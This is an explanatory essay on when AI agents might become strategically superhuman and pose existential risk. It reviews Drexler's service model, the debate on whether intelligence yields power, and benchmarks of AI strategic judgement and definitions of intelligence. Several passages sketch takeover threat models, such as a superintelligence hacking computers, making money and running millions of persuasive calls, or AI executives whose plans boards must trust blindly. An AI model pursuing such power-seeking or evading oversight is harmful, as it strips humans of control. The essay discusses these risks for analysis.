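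The author claims that AI agents won't pose an existential risk until some of them have human-level strategic ability, and that the risk will probably begin soon after that. On this view the risk doesn't depend on full generality, because an agent that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes can pay or persuade a person to solve them. A system better than the best human at everything would, by definition, be strategically superhuman, but it would also need many irrelevant skills, some of which may be harder for machines to acquire than strategy. AI systems that rapidly improve themselves also might not become great strategists. They would have to learn about people almost entirely without live contact, which might not be enough, though the author doubts that this would be a serious obstacle.

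*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes a similar threshold that Joseph Carlsmith, who made the brain estimates, had proposed earlier. It covers systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power. These tasks can include scientific research or engineering as well as strategy, so an agent that planned worse than a competent manager but caused a catastrophe by inventing a weapon could meet Carlsmith's threshold. Such an agent would also be a counterexample to the post's claim that strategic ability has to come first.

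Commenters raised two main objections to the proposal. The first is that the best human groups will also have AI tools, so the bar will keep rising and agents might never become "strategically superhuman", even if AI became arbitrarily powerful. The author accepted a moving bar, since human strategic ability changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for instance, made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter replied that people could then stay safe by keeping human groups more capable than the agents. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not think it the best hope, because AI agents could use most of the same aids. The exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain implants or genetic enhancement. Legal authority seems to be another exception, since an AI agent could copy a board's forecasting software but not its right to dismiss the chief executive.

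The other objection is that the definition mixes skill with resources. A commenter imagined running a small agent on a laptop, with little money and neither of the two safety conditions in place, and argued that humanity would clearly not have lost. The author replied that the definition is about taking strategic action in the real world, which requires more than reasoning well about strategy. On this view, an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, and an agent on a laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter remained unconvinced, but agreed that an AI system with better strategy than people and, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

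There is a principled case for measuring skill and resources together. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and other agents. If the context changes, the agent's performance will generally change too. Measuring skill and resources together seems right for judging how dangerous an agent is, because its money and connections matter as much as its cleverness. But someone choosing between two systems to run a company needs to know which would do better with that company's resources, and can find out only by testing both with the same resources.

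Acquiring resources is one of the skills being measured, so resources still count even when all agents start with the same amount. An agent that starts with $10,000 and ends with $10 billion has demonstrated this skill, unlike an agent that was given $10 billion.

### Superhuman services without a central agent

Superhuman ability could also arrive without any single agent that the measure applies to. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is an example. Together, the services could eventually do every kind of task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*,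 Drexler explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". This future would include agents, but as products for particular purposes, and none of them would have to be in charge.

Drexler uses biomedical research to show how this could work for a very broad goal. Different systems would design experiments, model cells, compare research proposals and manage projects. People would still oversee the main investments and the treatment of patients, using AI tools that describe the likely consequences of each proposal. They would not have to give a single system the goal of curing cancer and rely on it to infer which actions were unacceptable.

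Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions for themselves. Machines will probably take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles, but quality matters more than speed in strategy. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", and people can choose among them. A strategy that people take years to choose can still provide for a very fast response, as US nuclear strategy does.

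In such a world, the measure would give no score to any single AI system, because none would be making the central decisions. It would give a high score to organisations made up of people and services, without showing how much of the judgement was human. A chief executive who chooses from a menu of five excellent plans has left most of the modelling and all of the search for options to machines. Drexler suggests that under time pressure a leader could scan the menu and choose quickly on instinct. One could estimate how much the leader contributes by comparing the leader's choices with random picks from the same menu. If the random picks turned out about as well, the judgement came from the machines that produced the plans.

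The boundary may also move with use. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* describes an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society fairly gradually. In it, he apparently foresees chief executives who keep the title and the legal responsibility but leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. The AI would then be doing the central decision-making. Barak and Edelman think company boards would resist this if the AI could not explain its strategy. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, people can check whether the share goes up. An AI chief executive might follow a plan that, like some queen sacrifices in chess, makes sense only after someone works through an enormous number of possible replies, and the board would have to trust it blindly.

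Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, is less confident that people will have time to choose. He imagines governments whose AI agents trade dozens of strategic moves a day with other governments' agents, while leaders are afraid to intervene in case they fall behind. He bases this partly on a few exercises with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which he calls anecdotal evidence. Drexler answers such worries by suggesting that people could approve highly flexible strategies. But the more flexibility they approve, the more of the central decisions they hand over. Drexler's argument is strongest where a decision's consequences unfold slowly, as with building a factory, and weakest where opponents can exploit a delay.

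Drexler also distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". Bostrom used "superpower" for an ability, such as strategic planning or hacking, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, and many parties can have it at once. If every large company had superb strategic advice from AI, each would have a strategic supercapability but not a superpower. Like "superpower", "strategically superhuman" is a relative term, but it compares an agent only with the best human groups, so several agents could qualify at once.

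### Whether intelligence leads to power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) disputes the assumption that a good enough strategist will end up with power. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that, by this definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel concluded that he had defined power rather than intelligence.

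Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers isolated and rewarded a kind of strategic reasoning that matters less elsewhere. AI systems are also improving mostly through training on valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks has no strong connection with gaining power.

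Patel argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built a global empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel adds that test scores correlate only modestly with individuals' income but strongly with nations' success. The national correlation is weak evidence that intelligence causes success, because richer countries can afford better schools and healthcare, which raise scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everybody.

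Swedish data that Barak and Edelman cite give some support to the claim about individuals. On army entry tests, men who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average but earned only a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. Still, the executives' average score was higher than about 80% of men's, so the tests do seem to measure something that helps. The data also show only who gets these jobs, not how well they do them.

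A reader's reply to Patel makes a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be a strong input even though charisma, risk tolerance and a desire for power also matter. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* accepts that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, and calls power that comes from who someone is "keyholder" power. In *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, Aragorn becomes king because he is the heir, and not even the wizard Gandalf could take his place. But *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* also regards a good part of what people call charm as social intelligence. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "intelligence" means. If it includes understanding and persuading people, Stalin had more of it than Patel's alternative definition, the ability to manipulate abstract concepts, would suggest.

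People disagree about whether the human pattern would hold for AI. A comment on *Against intelligence* argues that it would not hold for a superintelligence, which would lie far outside the human range. With only an internet connection, such a system could find unknown security flaws, break into computers, make money, and hold millions of personalised, charismatic phone conversations at once. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion because a large advantage in intelligence does little to help an adult talk a child out of a toy. That argument seems to apply better to persuading one stubborn person than to calling millions to find the few who are easily persuaded.

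Other replies use Patel's point about groups to argue against him. Humans need trust and authority largely because they have to cooperate with people who have different abilities and aims. An AI system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies, so it may already be a group. A reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that a single system could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Human societies have to combine these abilities through institutions, which often put someone in charge who doesn't know what the physicists could make possible.

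Copying an AI system does not by itself give the copies a bank account, a vote or command of an army. They would have to earn these, steal them or receive them from people, and receiving them may be the easiest. If shareholders appointed an AI system to run a large company, it would have authority over thousands of employees on its first day, whether or not its strategic judgement was good.

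## How AI systems score on strategic judgement

Judgement is easiest to test in games, where the rules fix the aim, limit the options and determine who has won. Results become harder to interpret as tests come closer to running a real enterprise.

### Games with hidden information

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, which removes one of the main difficulties of real strategy. In Stratego, a board game that resembles a small war, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a player in Texas hold'em, a form of poker that machines had already mastered, can hold only 1,326 different hands.

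Hidden information changes what makes a move good. A chess player can pick the move that leads to the best position, but in Stratego the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. If a player charges only with strong pieces, the opponent will learn to avoid every charge, so the player should sometimes charge with a weak one. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent will start to attack the charging pieces. How often a player should make each move therefore depends on how often they make the others.

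Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. An earlier industrial project had spent millions without overtaking the best people. Ataraxos has three main parts:

- One network learned to play against itself, without human examples, as training made the moves that led to wins more likely. With hidden information this process can go round in circles, each new strategy merely beating the last. The researchers prevented this with a penalty that damps wild swings. They began with a strong penalty and large changes, and reduced both together as training went on.
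- A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the first network's games, where the right answers were on record.
- During a match, a search procedure takes likely arrangements of the hidden pieces from the second network, plays out possible moves against each arrangement, and adjusts the choice of move.

Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games played over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The terms favoured Niemeijer. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, he had time between games to look for its weaknesses, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

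In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar result in an online strategy game that also hides information and runs in real time. After seven days of training on four chips, their program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

Hidden information alone evidently doesn't stop AI from beating human strategists. But Ataraxos practised in a simulator that ran millions of moves a second, and Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Nobody can build such a simulator for the hotel software market. Stratego's rules also define winning, so players don't face the choice a company might between profit this year and survival in ten years.

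### Predicting which ventures will raise money

Over lunch at Bell Labs in 1943, Alan Turing told Claude Shannon that he wasn't interested in building a powerful brain, only a mediocre one like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. It would take in facts about prices and recommend whether to buy or sell. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) retells this story and reports a test that comes fairly close to what Turing wanted.

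The researchers took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products before they exist. A language model wrote an anonymous summary of each project, about 500 words long, that left out how much it had raised so far. About 20 models then read the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons that produced a full ranking. Success was measured by the total amount raised, which ranged from $10 to $481,926.

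The test was prospective, meaning that everyone made their predictions before the outcomes existed. This matters for language models because if one is asked to predict the fate of a 2019 project, its training data may include the outcome, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the model recalled the answer or predicted it. All 30 projects started after the models' training data ended. The researchers also collected the predictions within 72 hours and deposited them in a public archive before the fundraising closed, so they couldn't adjust the test to suit the results.

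The human predictions came from two groups. The first was 346 managers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared three pairs of projects for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus, and the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking. The second was three students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in areas such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital. Each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology, for $400.

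The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and averages 0 for random guessing.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | At least 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
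| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows that the managers put the right projects at the top, even though their overall ranking was poor. Five projects raised nearly 90% of all the money, so someone with funds for five investments would have done about as well following the managers as following one of the best models. The managers may have been lucky, though, since a single project accounted for about 41% of what the top five raised.

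Luck could also have affected the comparison between Gemini and the best investor. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of three. The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the pooled managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). Several other models scored above 0.60, and the leading ones remained among the strongest in a second sample of 26 projects with no human participants. It seems safe to conclude that the best models beat these people, but the study doesn't show how the models compare with the most successful venture capitalists.

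A model's general ability only loosely predicted its foresight. Claude models came near the bottom despite high scores on common benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accounted for about a third of the variation in foresight between models. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and programming each accounted for less than a tenth.

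Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. This is a problem for Drexler's idea that people should choose among options that machines suggest, because a person with worse judgement than the machine will sometimes discard its best suggestion. But the researchers only merged finished rankings, and a person who could question the model about its reasons might have improved the ranking.

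Fundraising is also a narrow kind of success. A project can raise $400,000 and never deliver its product. None of the forecasters had to run the project or deal with a competitor who copied it.

### Forecasting against the best people

General forecasting offers a stronger human comparison. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds tournaments in which AI bots compete with its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026, ten pros gave probabilities for 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the pros' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

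For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the pros gave to it. If the bots gave 60% and the pros 66%, the score is −9.5, and the minus sign means that the pros did better.

The bots' average was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the pros did. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest figure at −0.26. That difference of about 0.25% is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten pros still outscored every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. Picking the right bots makes a large difference, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

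ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017, about a year's progress at the models' recent pace, and its central projection was that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which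 often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up past data.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on superforecasters who last gave forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The institute compares them with newer systems by adjusting for the difficulty of each question, but the first group of superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its objection is still sound, and the institute warns that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

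The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and their results were also nearly level. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. These results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people over periods of weeks or months.

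Choosing a strategy requires more than forecasting well. Tournament forecasters are given their questions, whereas strategists have to find the right ones themselves, and the managers of the hotel-software firm failed because they never asked the right one. A person choosing between two plans also needs to know what would happen under each. The firm will carry out only one, so a tournament can score only the forecasts about that plan, even though forecasts about the rejected plan matter just as much to the choice.

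### Running a company for eight simulated years

A simulation can show where a series of decisions leads. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies.

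Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and even good management can only reduce the loss. The supercapacitor could replace it, but only after several years of steady investment, and a single small investment almost never pays off. Investing too much too early also fails, because it cuts the old business's profits, which pay for the new one. The simulation fires players who miss their sales forecasts badly or lose money three years in a row.

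The researchers disguised the exercise so that the models couldn't recall advice about it from their training data. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the supercapacitor, all weighted equally. For comparison, they used the past results of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school.

Early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 then beat the students' average, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place. But the more advanced models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below both the students' average and the earlier models. They earned high profits from the old battery and invested too little in the new one. The hotel-software firm had a similar problem, as the machines did well every quarter until the customers left.

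Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to succeed on other benchmarks at the expense of forward-looking judgement. The scoring may also explain the result, because the exercise doesn't tell players whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth, and two-thirds of the score depends on things other than profit. A model that aimed to make money over eight years could succeed and still get a low score. But choosing aims is part of central decision-making, and a manager who leaves the firm with a dying product has arguably chosen badly. The result is evidence of a real weakness in these models, though different score weights could make it look larger or smaller. Models released since then may not share it.

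Completing long tasks does not necessarily require this kind of judgement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is a useful measure of sustained work, since a model that loses track of what it is doing will fail long tasks. But METR chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. A model could work competently for a month on a product that no one should be building. In Back Bay Battery, the newer models made money for years by investing in the wrong battery, and a longer time horizon would only have helped them continue doing so.

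### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research to pursue is strategic judgement on a smaller scale. A laboratory commits months of work to an idea before knowing whether it will succeed, and the outcome may remain unclear for years. Researchers who test this ability therefore usually compare a model's assessments with those of human experts.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Agreement between them was only 53% before discussion, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, it was 68% on the judgements about which they felt strongly confident. The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that met this confidence condition and whose scores differed by at least two points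 out of five.

On these pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. To get this figure, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in a different discussion pair, then checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and most models scored close to chance. Fable 5 agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it apparently agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

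Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so luck may explain much of the order of the models. The gap between models and people is probably real, but the benchmark consists of pairs on which people had clear opinions. Researchers barely agree with each other on a typical pair, so it would be hard to define a good score on such pairs.

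Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of proposals in *SoundnessBench* and asked the more basic question of whether the planned experiments could properly test the idea. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They used the conference reviewers' scores to label proposals as sound or weak.

With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average and 74.0% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, those rates fell to 36.2% and 19.9%. The gap between the rates went from about 18 percentage points to 16, so the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals of both kinds without making them better at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4, the best model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the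 strict one.

The reviewers had seen complete papers, including results, so they may have marked some proposals down for faults not visible in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

Training can improve performance on a related task. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave models short descriptions of research questions from published papers and asked which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. In management research, they trained models on 4,479 earlier examples and tested them on 120 new ones. The best was a small model, with only 4 billion parameters:

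| Who judged the 120 management papers | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 frontier models without this training | 31.1% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Models trained in the same way also did well in seven other fields, and the best reached 85.5% in psychology. Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of examples, since GPT-5.5 did no better across the eight fields when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly. This fits Ord's expectation that extra thinking helps most when people can check solutions objectively.

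This result is impressive as prediction, but less so as judgement. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's prestige is only a proxy for a paper's quality. A model could learn that leading journals currently favour certain topics without learning whether those topics deserve it. The editors also had a harder task in one respect, because unlike the models, they had not just studied thousands of labelled examples. And every paper in the test had been published, so the test did not measure whether the models could recognise an idea that no journal would accept.

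### Why the results disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain why some of these results are so much better than others, because four of the studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the best predictions about Kickstarter, but did worse than the average MBA student at running the battery company. It also approved 86% of the weak proposals in SoundnessBench, and was one of the 11 models that averaged 31% at identifying journal tiers.

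The tests differ in what they count as a right answer, how much practice the AI system gets, and whom they compare it with.

| Test | What makes an answer right | Practice on the task | People compared | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Winning the game | A very large number of games | The most decorated player | Far better |
| Kickstarter | Money raised | None | Managers and three investors | Better overall |
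| Metaculus | What happened | Varies between bots | Forecasters with excellent records | About level |
| Back Bay Battery | Profit, revenue and new technology | None | Average MBA student | Better, then worse |
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | None | Other researchers | Worse |
| Journal tiers | Where the paper appeared | Thousands of examples, or none | Journal editors and board members | Better with practice |

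The same AI answers can score very differently against outcomes than against expert judgements. In the Kickstarter study, the top model had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised, while the top models had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 with the three investors' rankings. Judged only by agreement with the investors, the models would have looked mediocre, although they were right more often than the investors were. A low score on TASTE could also hide better judgement than the experts', since agreement with experts can't reveal performance above theirs. It could equally mean that the models are poor judges of research. To find out, someone would have to carry out a large sample of the proposals, including those the researchers disliked, and see which produced useful results.

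The form of the question also affects scores. Kickstarter forecasters chose between two projects, so a model that overrated every project could still rank them correctly. In SoundnessBench, the same generosity leads to wrong approvals. The question's form can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also do badly on TASTE, where they choose between two proposals.

Feedback explains much of the journal result. Across the eight fields, training on past decisions raised accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points over the same models without it, and small trained models beat much larger untrained ones. The larger models evidently lacked information about what journals accept, and more computation didn't supply it. Ataraxos had even better feedback, because every practice game ended in a definite result. Yet the models in the Kickstarter study did well without any special practice.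 One plausible reason is that predicting what the public will pay for largely means predicting people, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of what people write about the things they want. Their training data probably includes far less about which unpublished research plans went wrong, because failed plans leave few records.

A Kickstarter forecaster only has to judge options that someone else has supplied, but the manager in the battery simulation must also decide what to aim for, give up profit now for a chance of growth later, and keep paying for a new product through years of disappointing sales. Gemini could be good at judging options and still bad at these other parts of the job.

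The strength of the human comparison affects how impressive a result sounds. A system that beats Niemeijer at Stratego has beaten perhaps the best player ever, whereas a model that narrowly beats the average MBA student may still be worse than nearly half the class. The best models looked far better than managers who were paid $7.50 for three quick comparisons, and they matched professional forecasters on a different set of questions. A board considering putting an AI system in charge would want to compare it with the person they would otherwise appoint, but none of these studies recruited people for their success in running companies.

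## Definitions of general intelligence

How intelligent Gemini 2.5 Pro is overall depends on how much weight its good Kickstarter predictions get relative to its poor management of the battery company. A definition of general intelligence has to weight every task in this way. It also has to specify whether a system is judged by what it can already do or by how quickly it learns.

### Universal intelligence

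*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action.

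In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The formula adds up the agent's results across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

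- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance events.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
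- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple explanations.

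Under this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment. A program that also plans ahead would do better still. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward at each step, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and receives a much larger one. An agent that considers only its next reward will never choose to climb.

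The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate Υ, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. A tester can only estimate an agent's score, by trying it in a limited sample of environments.

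Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score on their measure of intelligence. They thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs of the time, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. Until someone estimates a human score, nobody can use the measure to show that a system outscores people.

### How the choice of language changes the ranking

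The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that serves as the language, and their formula doesn't specify which machine to use.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 1.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns the reverse. In one language, the shortest program for the first environment is 2 bits long and the shortest for the second is 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. In another language, the lengths are swapped.

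| | Weights 1/4 and 1/32 | Weights 1/32 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.256 | 0.081 |
| Agent B | 0.081 | 0.256 |

Although neither agent changes, A is about three times as intelligent as B in the first language and about a third as intelligent in the second.

The choice of language can greatly change an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter thought that complexity is nearly independent of the language, because a computer can run a program from another language with a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. An extra hundred bits hardly matter to the length of a billion-bit program, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30, and three bits are enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A fixed addition matters most for environments with short programs, and the measure depends mainly on these. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost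 all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can rank AIXI below every agent that starts with a different action. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. They chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The other environments keep a thousandth of their previous weight, which is equivalent to lengthening their programs by only about ten bits.

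A similar method can make almost any agent look highly intelligent. For example, an environment could behave normally until an agent acts, then give a reward of 0 forever. If this environment has enough weight, an agent that does nothing earns almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every agent a computer can run. They concluded that this kind of intelligence, which Hutter had helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

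These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. An ordinary programming language might well give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a principle for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard. The need to choose weights is also a problem for the idea of ranking minds on one scale.

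*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) instead weights tasks by how often they come up, defining a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. Under this definition, a hospital and a games company would get different rankings of the same models, which seems right because they need different things.

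Dhar and colleagues warn that models with the same average score can differ in important ways. Two models might each complete half of a set of tasks, one by doing all the easy ones and the other by succeeding and failing unpredictably. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and call a model more general if the spread is small. A program that could do only trivial tasks would count as very general by this measure, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

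### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. The Stratego program Ataraxos, for example, needed far more practice games than any person could play. Chollet defined intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency". In simplified form:

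efficiency ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows or can do before it starts to learn, and experience is the practice it gets. The difficulty of generalising reflects how much new situations differ from those it practised on. If two people become equally good at Portuguese, one after 100 hours and the other after 300, the faster learner seems more intelligent. But if the faster learner already spoke Spanish, the difference in priors may explain the result.

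The denominator of this formula is hard to measure because there is no common unit for what a language model gets from its training text and what a person gets from evolution and childhood. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to reduce this problem by using unfamiliar puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object.

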